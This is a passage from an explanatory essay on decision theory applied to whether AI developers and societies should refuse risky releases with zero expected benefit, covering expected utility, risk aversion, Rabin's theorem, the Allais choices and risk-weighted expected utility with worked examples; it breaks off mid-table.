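# Gambles with zero expected benefit: when risk-averse AI developers and societies should refuse them

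## What a zero-expected-benefit gamble is

A zero-expected-benefit gamble is a risky choice that is worth exactly as much, on average, as the alternative. Such gambles are useful in the theory of choice because average value can't explain why someone accepts or refuses one. There must be some other reason, and the obvious candidate is the person's attitude to risk.

Suppose an artificial intelligence (AI) company must decide whether to release a newly trained system. The release will very probably do a modest amount of good, but there is a small chance that the system will cause a disaster. The disaster would be so large that, averaged over all possible outcomes, the harm cancels the good. May the company release the system, and should a society that can stop the release do so?

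Developers already argue about choices roughly like this, though without agreed numbers. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, drawing on Axios reporting, describes a dispute among employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some think the companies can still fix the safety problems of their unreleased models, and others want training to stop. The article links those models to new mathematical proofs and to serious security incidents. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* adds that staff have discussed whether the public should get the most capable models at all.

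### Expected value, variance and skew

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely something is. For dice, one can estimate it by counting the results of many throws. A new AI system is released only once, so the number has to come from somewhere else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* allows a probability to be read as an objective chance, a person's degree of belief, or the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. The last two are the realistic readings for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risk from AI with the risk that engineers saw before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, acknowledges that such probabilities are often imprecise and contested, and that analysts have to derive them from experts' qualitative judgements. It argues that nothing better is available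 when a choice cannot be put off.

Given the probabilities, the expected value of an option is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

$$E = \sum_i p_i x_i$$

Variance measures how widely the outcomes spread around their mean. It is the average of the squared differences between each outcome and the mean. Squaring removes the sign, so a loss of 99 and a gain of 99 add the same amount. Skew measures which side has the longer tail. It is the average of the cubed differences, divided by the variance raised to the power 3/2 so that the result does not depend on the units. Cubing keeps the sign and gives far outcomes much more weight, so a small chance of a very large loss makes the skew strongly negative.

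Consider three gambles, each measured against an alternative worth 0 for certain.

| Gamble | Outcomes | Mean | Variance | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50% chance of +9.95, 50% chance of −9.95 | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| Rare-loss | 99% chance of +1, 1% chance of −99 | 0 | 99 | −9.85 |
| Rare-gain | 99% chance of −1, 1% chance of +99 | 0 | 99 | +9.85 |

The rare-loss gamble has a mean of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0. Its variance is 0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 99² = 0.99 + 98.01 = 99, so its standard deviation is the square root of 99, or about 9.95. To find the skew, divide the average cubed outcome, 0.99 − 9,702.99 = −9,702, by 99 to the power 3/2, about 985, which gives −9.85. The rare-gain gamble has the same mean and variance, but its skew is +9.85.

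The hypothetical release resembles the rare-loss gamble, while a long-shot research project that usually wastes its budget and occasionally finds a cure resembles the rare-gain gamble. An analyst who reports only the mean and the variance will describe the two identically, and will describe a plain coin toss for 9.95 the same way. That is a serious defect in a summary of risk, because most of what people want to know is whether they face a small chance of disaster or a small chance of a windfall.

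The economists Ebert and Wiesen (2009), in *An experimental methodology testing for prudence and third-order preferences*, call two gambles that mirror each other in this way a Mao pair, after the author of a 1970 study. They prove that the members of such a pair also have the same kurtosis, a measure of how much of the spread comes from extreme outcomes, so reporting kurtosis would not help tell them apart. It is about 98 for both the rare-loss and the rare-gain gamble. They also prove that mean, variance and skew together determine a two-outcome gamble completely. By their formula, the only two-outcome gamble with a mean of 0, a variance of 99 and a skew of −9.85 is a 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of −99.

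Real decisions have more than two possible outcomes, so mean, variance and skew are not enough to compare the options. *Risk, Return, Skewness and Preference* shows that a risk-averse investor with ordinary preferences can choose a project with a lower mean, a higher variance and a less favourable skew over one that is better on all three. So although skew describes how the three gambles in the table differ, it is a poor substitute for looking at the whole range of things a released system might do.

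Ebert and Wiesen ran a laboratory test with 72 subjects to see whether people care which outcome an extra risk is attached to when the overall mean and variance stay the same. In one question, subjects faced a coin toss between losing nothing and losing 40. They also faced an extra gamble, with a 90% chance of gaining 13.3 and a 10% chance of losing 120, which could be attached to either outcome of the toss. The gamble's average is practically zero, so moving it changes neither the overall mean nor the overall variance. Attaching it to the outcome where they lose nothing gives the higher skew, and economists call a consistent preference for that arrangement prudence. Across the whole experiment, 65% of decisions were prudent, and Ebert and Wiesen could classify 34 subjects (47%) as prudent and only 8% as the reverse. This is a clear but far from universal tendency, observed at laboratory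 stakes, and it doesn't show whether people are right to choose this way.

### Zero in outcomes and zero in utility

The table doesn't specify the unit. "+1" could mean a million dollars, a life saved, a year of life or something more abstract, and a gamble with zero expected benefit in one unit can have a nonzero expected benefit in another.

Take a release with a 99% chance of producing $1 billion of benefits and a 1% chance of killing 9,900 people. If an analyst prices a life at $10 million, the expected gain is $990 million, the expected loss is $990 million, and the release is a zero-expected-benefit gamble in money. At $5 million a life the same release is comfortably positive. In lives alone it is a loss of 99 on average, whatever the price. (The figures are invented; the dependence on the price is not.)

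Counting in life-years avoids the price, but people may refuse a gamble that leaves their expected life-years unchanged. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes a coin toss in which heads doubles your remaining lifespan and tails kills you at once. For someone with 40 years left, that is an even chance of 80 years or none, which averages 40. Bostrom expects that few people would accept the toss, and that people might still refuse if heads also came with $10,000 or an extra year of life.

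Those who refuse are risk-averse about years of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in the companion entry on rivals to expected utility, gives the standard definition for money: a risk-averse person prefers a sure sum to any gamble that averages the same sum. So someone who is risk-averse in a given unit has a reason to refuse every gamble in the table, as well as the even gamble, when the alternative is a certain 0 in that unit. The same entry has an example that distinguishes two sources of this aversion.

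Suppose two people can each have one cup of coffee for certain, or toss a coin for either two cups or none. Measured in cups, the toss has zero expected benefit, because it also yields one cup on average. Both people refuse it, but for different reasons. One can't tolerate more than a cup, so a second is worthless to her and the toss gives her only half a cup's worth of enjoyment on average. The other enjoys every cup as much as the last, so for him the toss has zero expected benefit in enjoyment too. He refuses it because he wants a guaranteed minimum and would give that up only for a large upside.

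Enjoyment here stands in for utility, the number decision theorists attach to each outcome to show how good it is for the agent. Under expected utility theory, the dominant account of rational choice, an agent should pick the option with the highest expected utility, and options with equal expected utility are tied. So if a gamble's expected benefit is zero when measured in utility, the agent is indifferent and may take it or refuse it.

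How much that answer settles depends on what the utilities measure. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) uses a medical case to explain the two main interpretations. A patient who values each remaining year equally can choose a safe treatment that will shorten their life by two years or a risky one with a 10% chance of shortening it by 18. The risky treatment has an average loss of 1.8 years, slightly less than the safe one. If the possible loss were 20 years instead of 18, the average losses would be equal.

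On one reading, utility measures only how much the patient values the outcomes. Her utility then rises in a straight line with years of life, so treatments with equal expected years have equal expected utility, and expected utility theory gives her no reason to prefer the safe one. If she may reasonably prefer it anyway, which the paper describes as intuitive, the theory needs amending. On the other reading, utility is whatever set of numbers reproduces her choices, including her cautious ones. Her utility function then curves to reflect her dread of losing 20 years, and the risky treatment has lower expected utility than the safe one. A gamble that still had zero expected benefit after that adjustment would leave her indifferent by definition, because her utilities already reflect every reason she might have to refuse.

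Much confusion about whether one should refuse a zero-expected-benefit gamble comes from switching between these readings. Someone who says that a fair bet is rationally neutral is usually thinking of utility, while someone who says that only a fool would stake everything on one is usually thinking of money or lives, so the two need not disagree.

The effect can be large. Bostrom also calculates the level of risk at which launching superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, would leave the life expectancy of people now alive unchanged. He assumes they have 40 years left without it and 1,400 with it if all goes well, so a launch with probability *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40. The break-even risk is about 97%, so a launch at that risk is a zero-expected-benefit gamble in life-years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead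 calculates the break-even risk in utility, for an imagined planner who chooses for the whole of society. If economic growth accelerates to 30% a year, future welfare is discounted at 3%, and risk aversion is fairly ordinary (1.5 on a scale where 0 is neutral), the planner is indifferent at an extinction risk of about 0.0028%.

The two results differ by a factor of more than 30,000. The change of unit doesn't explain the whole difference, since one calculation counts longer lives, the other counts faster growth, and only one discounts the future. Still, "the gains and losses cancel out" conveys almost no information without a stated unit.

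### Zero compared with what

The zero point of utility is also arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on expected utility gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 60%. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry and unburdened is worth 10, so taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. Adding 100 to every outcome changes these to 105 and 104, but taking the umbrella is still better by 1. Zero is therefore meaningful only as the difference between two options' expected utilities.

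Money and lives have natural zeros, but a benefit in either must still be measured against something, which government economists call the baseline. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) defines the baseline for new rules as "the best assessment of the way the world would evolve absent the proposed regulation", and warns its analysts that the choice of baseline can profoundly influence the result.

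The expected benefit of releasing the same system depends on the alternative. Suppose the release is the rare-loss gamble, which has the same expected value as never building the system. If waiting a year would halve the chance of disaster to 0.5% but lose 0.2 in delayed benefits, waiting has an expected value of 0.995 − 0.495 − 0.2 = 0.3, so releasing today is worse by 0.3. Now suppose instead that a careless rival is about to release a similar system with a 2% chance of the same disaster, and that releasing first would prevent this. The rival's release has an expected value of 0.98 − 1.98 = −1, so releasing today is better by 1.

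A developer who wants to release can therefore nearly always find a baseline that favours doing so. The EPA guidelines offer some protection because they require a baseline that reflects likely outcomes and exclude outlier scenarios. Under these guidelines, a developer could not base its comparison on the most reckless competitor imaginable, but might be able to base it on a competitor who really is six months behind.

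Often the baseline is itself a gamble. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, doing nothing is one option among others. Bostrom writes that the choice is not "between a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture", because a world without superintelligence has dangers of its own. Keeping a finished model inside the company doesn't guarantee an outcome of 0 either. Anthropic told Axios, according to Business Today, that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. A preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average settles the choice only when one option is sure. When both are risky, a risk-averse agent has to compare their spreads of outcomes, and refusing the release may be the riskier course.

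Whether a gamble has zero expected benefit also depends on whose gains and losses are counted, which the EPA guidelines call standing. Their most inclusive option counts everyone the decision may affect, wherever and whenever they live. The guidelines also require that any group whose costs are counted has its benefits counted too. A company that counts only its own revenue and liabilities is using a much narrower standing than a government would. If most of the −99 falls on people outside the company, a release with zero expected benefit for society can look very attractive to the firm.

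The question becomes definite once we specify the alternative, the unit of outcomes (such as money, lives or life-years) and the group of people whose outcomes count. Suppose an AI developer or a society can take a risky option that has the same expected value as the alternative, but whose worst outcome is far worse than its typical one. Is it permissible, or even required, to refuse the option because of how its risks are spread? Does the answer change if the alternative is also risky?

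## Risk aversion as diminishing returns

Under expected utility theory, someone can rationally refuse a gamble with zero expected monetary gain if each extra unit of money is worth less to them than the one before. Losing 50 would hurt them more than winning 50 would help, so taking the gamble would lower their expected utility.

### From Bernoulli to the axioms

The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli made this argument in a Latin paper of 1738, which appeared in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). He described a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli thought the man could sensibly sell it for 9,000, although it pays 10,000 on average, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. The ticket has the same expected value for both men, so expected value can't explain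 why one should sell and the other buy.

His explanation was that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns. If *x* is wealth, *y* is utility and *b* is a constant, then *dy* = *b dx*/*x*. Adding up these small gains from an initial wealth of *a* gives a logarithm:

$$y = b \log \frac{x}{a}$$

With this function, a gamble is worth the geometric mean of the possible final fortunes, weighted by their probabilities. Bernoulli considered two players who each own 100 ducats and stake 50 on a fair game. Each has an even chance of ending with 50 or 150 ducats. That prospect is worth √(50 × 150), or about 87 ducats, so playing is equivalent to losing about 13. For a player who owned 200 ducats, the same bet would be equivalent to losing only about 6.

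Bernoulli concluded that anyone who stakes money on a fair bet acts irrationally. The modern theory claims less than that. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in the 1947 edition of their book on game theory, derived the rule of maximising expected utility from conditions on an agent's preferences. A standard version has four:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
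- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then B is worse than some mixture of A and C and better than some other mixture of them.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B when the remaining 90% leads to the same thing in both cases, and likewise for any other percentage.

An agent who satisfies all four conditions behaves as if she assigned a number to each outcome and chose the option with the highest expected number. *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility* (Marschak, 1950) also derives expected utility from four postulates. Independence is the most disputed condition, and many people violate it in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais.

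The axioms do not fix the shape of the utility function. An agent who values every ducat equally satisfies them, and so does Bernoulli's cautious gambler, who values each extra ducat less than the last. On this theory, the first can rationally take a fair bet and the second can rationally refuse it.

### Why a concave function rejects every fair gamble

A utility function is concave if it flattens as outcomes improve. Take any gamble with mean μ and draw the straight line that touches the curve at μ. A concave curve never rises above that line, so for every outcome *x*:

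$$u(x) \le u(\mu) + u'(\mu)(x - \mu)$$

Now average both sides over the outcomes. The last term vanishes, because the average of *x* − μ is zero, and what remains is Jensen's inequality:

$$E[u(x)] \le u(\mu)$$

The right-hand side is the utility of getting the mean for certain. If the function is strictly concave and the outcome is uncertain, the gamble is strictly worse. So when the alternative is certain, an agent with diminishing returns in some unit should refuse every gamble with zero expected benefit in that unit.

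Jensen's inequality is not enough if the alternative is also risky. In the lecture notes *Increasing Risk*, Moss explains a test that the economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz proposed for two gambles with the same mean. Every risk-averse agent likes the first gamble at least as much as the second exactly when the first can be turned into the second by moving probability from the centre to the tails without changing the mean.

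One of Bernoulli's merchants faces such a choice. He owns 4,000 ducats of goods at home and must bring another 8,000 ducats' worth across a sea where one ship in ten sinks. He can load everything on one ship or split it between two, and either way he can expect 7,200 ducats' worth to arrive. Compared with using two ships, using one is therefore a gamble with zero expected benefit. With logarithmic utility, the cargo is worth 6,751 ducats to him on one ship and 7,033 on two. He should split it, and so should any other risk-averse merchant.

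Many pairs of gambles fail the test, however. The even gamble and the rare-loss gamble have the same variance, and moving probability outwards always raises the variance, so neither is a spread of the other. If keeping an AI system inside the company carries risks like those of the even gamble, and releasing it carries risks like those of the rare-loss gamble, risk aversion alone doesn't determine which is better.

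### The price of avoiding a gamble

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that an agent values exactly as much as the gamble. The risk premium is the gamble's mean minus its certainty equivalent, which is the most expected value the agent would give up to avoid the risk. *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (Pratt, 1964) relates this premium to the shape of the utility function.

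For a small gamble with mean zero and variance σ², the derivation takes two approximations. Paying a premium π lowers utility by about π*u*′(*x*), where *u*′ is the value of one more unit. Facing the gamble lowers expected utility by about half the variance times −*u*″(*x*), where *u*″ is the rate at which that value changes. Setting the two equal gives

$$\pi \approx \frac{1}{2}\sigma^2\left(-\frac{u''(x)}{u'(x)}\right)$$

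The ratio in brackets is absolute risk aversion. Kenneth Arrow arrived at it too, and economists call it the Arrow–Pratt measure. Multiplying it by *x* gives the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, which suits gambles that put a share of one's wealth at stake. The functions with the same γ at every level are

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma} \quad (\gamma \ne 1), \qquad u(x) = \log x \quad (\gamma = 1)$$

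Suppose an agent starts with a stock of 100 and faces each of the three gambles. The rare-loss gamble leaves her with 101 with probability 0.99 and 1 with probability 0.01. With logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalent is 101^0.99 × 1^0.01, or about 96.4. With γ = 2, utility is −1/*x*, so expected utility is −(0.99/101 + 0.01/1), or about −0.0198, and the certainty equivalent is 50.5.

| Gamble | Certainty equivalent, γ = 1 | Risk premium, γ = 1 | Certainty equivalent, γ = 2 | Risk premium, γ = 2 |
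|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 99.5 | 0.5 | 99.0 | 1.0 |
| Rare-gain | 99.7 | 0.3 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare-loss | 96.4 | 3.6 | 50.5 | 49.5 |

Pratt's approximation uses only the variance, so it gives a premium of about 0.5 for all three gambles when γ = 1 and about 1.0 when γ = 2. This is accurate for the even gamble. For the rare-loss gamble it is too low by a factor of 7 when γ = 1 and 50 when γ = 2, because the formula is meant for small risks and this gamble carries a 1% chance of losing 99% of everything.

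### When the loss reaches zero

An agent who loses the rare-loss gamble still has 1. If losing left her with nothing, an agent with logarithmic utility would refuse the gamble however small the chance of losing, because log 0 is minus infinity and no finite gain could offset it. The same is true for every γ above 1. Bernoulli accepted this conclusion, writing that a man who risks his entire fortune "acts like a simpleton", however much he might win.

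When γ is below 1, losing all wealth reduces utility by a finite amount. Suppose γ = 0.5, so that utility is proportional to the square root of wealth, and an agent with wealth of 100 faces a 1% chance of losing it all and a 99% chance of gaining 1.01. The gamble is fair on average, and its certainty equivalent is 99, so the agent would pay at most 1 to avoid it.

It's hard to believe that even the smallest chance of ruin outweighs any benefit. People accept a tiny risk of death when they cross a road to buy a newspaper. An agent who refused all such risks would also violate the continuity axiom, which requires that some small enough chance of the worst outcome be acceptable. One way to avoid this problem is to define zero wealth more narrowly. Bernoulli counted the ability to earn a living as wealth, even for a beggar, so in his sense only someone who starves has nothing. A company that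 loses all its capital has not reached that point, since its staff and investors usually have other resources.

Economists who study extinction have another way to avoid treating it as infinitely bad. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) sets the utility of death at zero and adds a constant to the utility of being alive, so that life at today's consumption is better than death by a finite amount. Logarithmic utility then allows a tradeoff between extinction risk and growth, although it still makes survival with zero consumption infinitely bad.

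### Why the direction of the tail matters

In the table, the rare-loss gamble is much worse than the rare-gain gamble despite having the same variance. The difference comes from the third derivative of the utility function, *u*‴. When it is positive, the value of an extra unit falls faster at low levels of wealth than at high ones, so uncertainty among the bad outcomes lowers expected utility more than equal uncertainty among the good ones.

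For these two gambles the connection is exact. Subtract the expected utility of the rare-loss gamble from that of the rare-gain gamble:

$$0.99\,u(99) + 0.01\,u(199) - 0.99\,u(101) - 0.01\,u(1)$$

If *u* is quadratic, the result is 0, because the gambles share a mean and a variance. Any four-point sum that vanishes for every quadratic is a multiple of the third derivative at some point between the extremes, and here the result is 3,234 × *u*‴. An agent whose third derivative is positive everywhere therefore prefers the rare-gain gamble. A risk-averse agent with quadratic utility is indifferent between the two, though she would take a sure 100 over either. By the same reasoning, the even gamble ranks between the other two when *u*‴ is positive, which risk aversion alone does not determine.

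Carmen Menezes, Charles Geiss and John Tressler gave the general result in 1980. Zeng and Stapleton recount in *Downside Risk Aversion and the Downside Risk Premium* that the three defined an increase in downside risk as a change that moves risk towards the worse outcomes while preserving the mean and the variance. Agents dislike every such change exactly when their utility functions have a positive third derivative. Every function in the γ family has one when γ is above 0.

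In *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, Kimball (1989) relates the same derivative to how people prepare for risk. He uses −*u*‴/*u*″ to measure prudence, the tendency to prepare for uncertainty, which he distinguishes from risk aversion, the dislike of uncertainty and the wish to avoid it. In his model, a consumer whose utility function has a positive third derivative saves more when her future income becomes riskier. The mostly prudent choices in Ebert and Wiesen's experiment fit the same pattern.

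A simple adjustment for skew works badly for large risks. Zeng and Stapleton give the next term of the approximate premium, which depends on the third derivative of utility and the average cubed deviation. For the rare-loss gamble with γ = 2, adding this term raises the estimate from about 1 to about 2, but the true premium is 49.5. Zeng and Stapleton also find that none of five published measures of the strength of downside risk aversion consistently predicts how much an agent would pay to avoid a large downside risk, probably because even higher derivatives matter.

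### What an upside can buy

A utility function is bounded above if no outcome's utility can exceed some ceiling. The Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested such a function in a 1728 letter that Bernoulli quotes. Cramer wanted to explain why nobody would pay much to play the St Petersburg game, even though its expected payout is infinite. He supposed that money beyond about 17 million ducats would bring him no additional pleasure.

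In the γ family, utility has an upper limit whenever γ is above 1. With γ = 2, increasing a stock from 100 to infinity raises utility by 0.01, from −0.01 to 0, and reducing it from 100 to 50 lowers utility by the same amount. An agent with this function will therefore refuse a coin toss that might halve her stock, however large the finite prize.

If *B* is the ceiling, *w* the present stock and *l* what remains after the loss, the highest acceptable probability of loss is

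$$p_{\max} = \frac{B - u(w)}{B - u(l)}$$

For a fall from 100 to 1 with γ = 2, this is 0.01/1, or exactly 1%. So the agent would refuse the rare-loss gamble for any finite gain, and would be indifferent only if the 99% chance of gaining 1 became a 99% chance of infinite wealth. Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, so raising the gain from 1 to about 4.8 is enough to make the agent indifferent.

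The same contrast applies to extinction. In Jones's simplest model of AI, at the lower of his two illustrative risk levels, raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable chance of extinction from about 33% to 4%.

The ceiling is plausible for one person's consumption, since a person can enjoy only so many meals and houses. It is less plausible for a benefit that reaches more and more people. If the function is bounded in the number of lives saved, then beyond some point saving another million people hardly matters.

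### Rabin's objection

The theory explains caution about large losses fairly well, but the economist Matthew Rabin showed that it can't also explain a general dislike of small gambles. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), he considers someone who turns down a coin toss to lose $100 or gain $110, which seems a common and harmless sort of caution. If she has a concave utility function over total wealth and would turn down this toss at every level of wealth, she must also turn down a coin toss to lose $1,000 or gain any amount, however large.

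To see why, divide her wealth into steps of $110. Since she refuses the toss, her next $110 is worth less to her than her last $100. By concavity, her last $100 is worth at most 10/11 of her last $110. So each step is worth less than 10/11 of the step below it, and this holds all the way up. The values of the steps above her present wealth shrink so fast that all of them together, however many there are, are worth less than 11 times the first one:

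$$1 + \frac{10}{11} + \left(\frac{10}{11}\right)^2 + \dots = 11$$

Each $110 step down is worth more than 1.1 times the step above it, so eight steps down, a loss of $880, are together worth more than 12.5 times the first step up. Losing $880 therefore does more harm than any gain could do good, and losing $1,000 does even more harm.

The argument doesn't require her to refuse the small toss at every level of wealth. Suppose she would refuse it only at wealth levels from $880 below her present one to $11,000 above it. At the top of that range, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it is worth to her now, and she must still refuse to risk $880 on a coin toss for a prize of $2 million.

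Ordinary values of γ don't lead to the absurdity because they don't make an agent refuse the small gamble. Someone with logarithmic utility turns down Rabin's toss only if her total wealth is below $1,100. Someone with $100,000 would need a γ of about 90 to refuse it. More generally, the premium for a small fair gamble is roughly proportional to the square of the stakes. If the even gamble is cut to a hundredth of its size, an agent with logarithmic utility and a stock of 100 would give up only 0.00005 to avoid it.

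Rabin's theorem therefore doesn't weaken the case for refusing catastrophic gambles, but it undermines diminishing returns as an explanation of why people refuse trivial ones. One alternative explanation is narrow framing, in which people judge a gamble without considering the rest of their wealth or the other risks they face. Another, which Rabin favoured, is loss aversion, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size.

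James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj reply that Rabin has refuted only one version of expected utility. As Schechter (2006) summarises the exchange in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, they hold that the problem arises when utility depends on total wealth but not when it depends on income. An agent can then dislike small losses from her current wealth without her behaviour at one level of wealth constraining her behaviour at another. Critics answer that this gives up much of what made the theory attractive, because the same final wealth can now be good or bad depending on where the agent started.

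Abandoning expected utility does not automatically remove the difficulty either. Safra and Segal (2008) show in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that similar arguments apply to general alternatives to expected utility.

Narrow framing and loss aversion work better as descriptions of how a developer's staff may act than as reasons for company policy. A developer that refuses a small fair gamble loses nothing on average, but with the same attitude it would also refuse small gambles that are worth taking, such as Rabin's toss, which has an expected gain of $5.

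### Which γ, and whose stock

Diminishing returns can justify a developer or a government in refusing a fair gamble, but they don't determine how large an expected gain either should demand before taking a risk. That depends on γ, and the rare-loss premium rises from 3.6 to 49.5 as γ goes from 1 to 2. Jones notes that a large literature in macroeconomics concentrates on values of 1 and above, but this modelling convention doesn't establish which value a government ought to use. People's choices over small bets don't establish it either, because Rabin's theorem shows that those choices would imply absurd values.

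With logarithmic utility, a larger stock also makes an agent less averse to the same gamble. An agent with 10,000 instead of 100 would give up only about 0.005 to avoid the rare-loss gamble. Bernoulli used this effect to explain insurance. A merchant with a cargo worth 10,000 rubles and a 5% chance of losing it should pay 800 to insure it if his other wealth is below about 5,000 rubles, although his expected loss is only 500. An insurer with more than about 14,000 should be willing to insure him at that price. A government can often insure a company in the same way, but if a society could lose most of what it has, there is nobody richer to take on the risk.

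Finally, the argument applies only when outcomes are measured in units that have diminishing returns. A second million dollars may well do a person less good than the first, but the thousandth person saved from a disaster benefits as much from living as the first. A government that counts every life equally has a γ of 0 in lives, so diminishing returns give it no reason to refuse a gamble that doesn't change the expected number of deaths.

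## Rules that give worse outcomes extra weight

A government that counts every life equally may still prefer 99 certain deaths to a 1% chance of 9,900. Its utility is linear in lives, so it may be giving the worst outcome more weight than its probability.

### The Allais choices

In 1953, Maurice Allais published the best-known evidence that people choose this way. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* uses a version with prizes of $1 million and $5 million. The gambles can be pictured as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

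| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $5m | $0 |
| B | $0 | $1m | $1m |
| C | $1m | $5m | $0 |
| D | $1m | $1m | $1m |

Most people prefer A to B, because a 10% chance of $5 million seems much better than an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer D to C, because D guarantees $1 million, while C might leave them with nothing.

No utility function allows both preferences. Set the utility of $0 at 0. Someone who prefers A to B must have 0.10*u*($5m) > 0.11*u*($1m). Someone who prefers D to C must have *u*($1m) > 0.89*u*($1m) + 0.10*u*($5m). Subtracting 0.89*u*($1m) from both sides leaves 0.11*u*($1m) > 0.10*u*($5m), the reverse of the first inequality. The contradiction holds whatever utilities the two prizes have, so changing the curvature of the utility function doesn't remove it.

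The table also shows why these choices violate the independence axiom. On tickets 1–89, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. On the other eleven tickets, choosing between A and B is the same as choosing between C and D. Under expected utility theory, the first 89 tickets should therefore make no difference, but they matter to many people because in the second choice they make the payoff of one option certain.

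Buchak thinks such people may be perfectly rational. In her view, an agent has to settle how much she values each outcome, how likely each one is, and how far she will risk something worse for a chance of something better. The coffee drinker who enjoys every cup equally but still wants one guaranteed is cautious about taking that risk.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's rule is risk-weighted expected utility (REU). List the outcomes from worst, *x*₁, to best, *x*ₙ, and let *P*ᵢ be the probability of getting *x*ᵢ or something better. Then

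$$REU = u(x_1) + r(P_2)\,[u(x_2) - u(x_1)] + \dots + r(P_n)\,[u(x_n) - u(x_{n-1})]$$

The first term is the utility of the worst outcome, since the agent is certain to do at least that well. The second is the improvement in utility from the worst outcome to the second worst, multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of getting the second-worst outcome or better. Each later term adds the next improvement in the same way. The risk function *r* runs from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1 and never decreases. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

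Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, applies the rule to someone choosing between a start-up and a dull, stable job worth 4. The start-up has a 20% chance of being worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so the two jobs are almost tied. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the start-up is worth

$$1 + 0.8^2 \times 3 + 0.3^2 \times 2 + 0.01^2 \times 1 \approx 3.10$$

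and the stable job is clearly better. Someone with *r*(*p*) = √*p* gives the better outcomes extra weight, values the start-up at 4.88 and takes it. Buchak regards both people as rational.

The economist John Quiggin proposed a rule of the same form in 1982. According to *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (2025), he proposed it because people's actual choices violate expected utility. In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Easwaran (2026) notes that Buchak's rule is formally identical to Quiggin's, and that her contribution was to treat it as an account of how people may rationally choose.

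An agent with the squared risk function values a gamble at the average result of playing it twice and keeping the worse result, because the chance that both plays reach a given level is the square of the chance that a single play does. With *r*(*p*) = *p*³, the agent values the gamble at the average worst result of three plays.

With the risk function *p*², the Allais choices fit if $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as $1 million. If utility were proportional to money, $5 million would be worth five times as much, so the choices fit only for someone who also gains less utility from each extra dollar as their money increases.

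### Zero in utility without indifference

Under REU, zero expected benefit in utility no longer has to mean indifference. An agent whose *r*(*p*) is below *p* for every *p* strictly between 0 and 1 must refuse every gamble with zero expected utility when the alternative is a certain 0. To prove this, subtract the REU of the gamble from its expected utility:

$$EU - REU = \sum_{i=2}^{n} [P_i - r(P_i)]\,[u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})] > 0$$

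Every *P*ᵢ in the sum is strictly between 0 and 1 and every improvement is positive, so a gamble with an expected utility of 0 has an REU below 0, while a sure 0 has an REU of 0.

Under this rule, the government has a reason for caution even with a straight-line utility in lives. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 1% chance of 9,900 deaths is as bad as 197 certain deaths, about twice the expected number. The rule also works when both options are risky. Even if Bernoulli's merchant valued every ducat equally, he should still split his cargo, because it would be worth 6,480 ducats to him on one ship and 6,545 on two.

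The rule also avoids the absurdity in Rabin's argument. With linear utility and *p*² weighting, an agent refuses a coin toss to lose $100 or gain $110, but she would risk $1,000 on a coin toss for any prize above $3,000. Safra and Segal's results suggest that the rule may avoid the absurdity only partly.

But this agent also refuses any coin toss unless the prize is at least three times the loss, however small the stakes. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) discusses the rule in connection with AI agents and gives the example of a bet with an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 200. The bet's expected value is 50, but its value under *p*² is −25. A developer that applied the same function to every minor product decision would turn down many good bets, and the forgone gains would add up.

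### Why the rule may not guard against disaster

A rule that gives worse outcomes extra weight might seem to penalize the rare-loss gamble most. The table gives the value of the gamble in each running example, assuming straight-line utility.

| Gamble | *r*(*p*) = *p* | *r*(*p*) = *p*² | *r*(*p*) = *p*³ | *r*(*p*) = 1 − √(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | −4.98 | −7.46 | −4.12 |
| Rare-loss | 0 | −0.99 | −1.97 | −9.00 |
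| Rare-gain | 0 | −0.99 | −1.00 | −0.50 |

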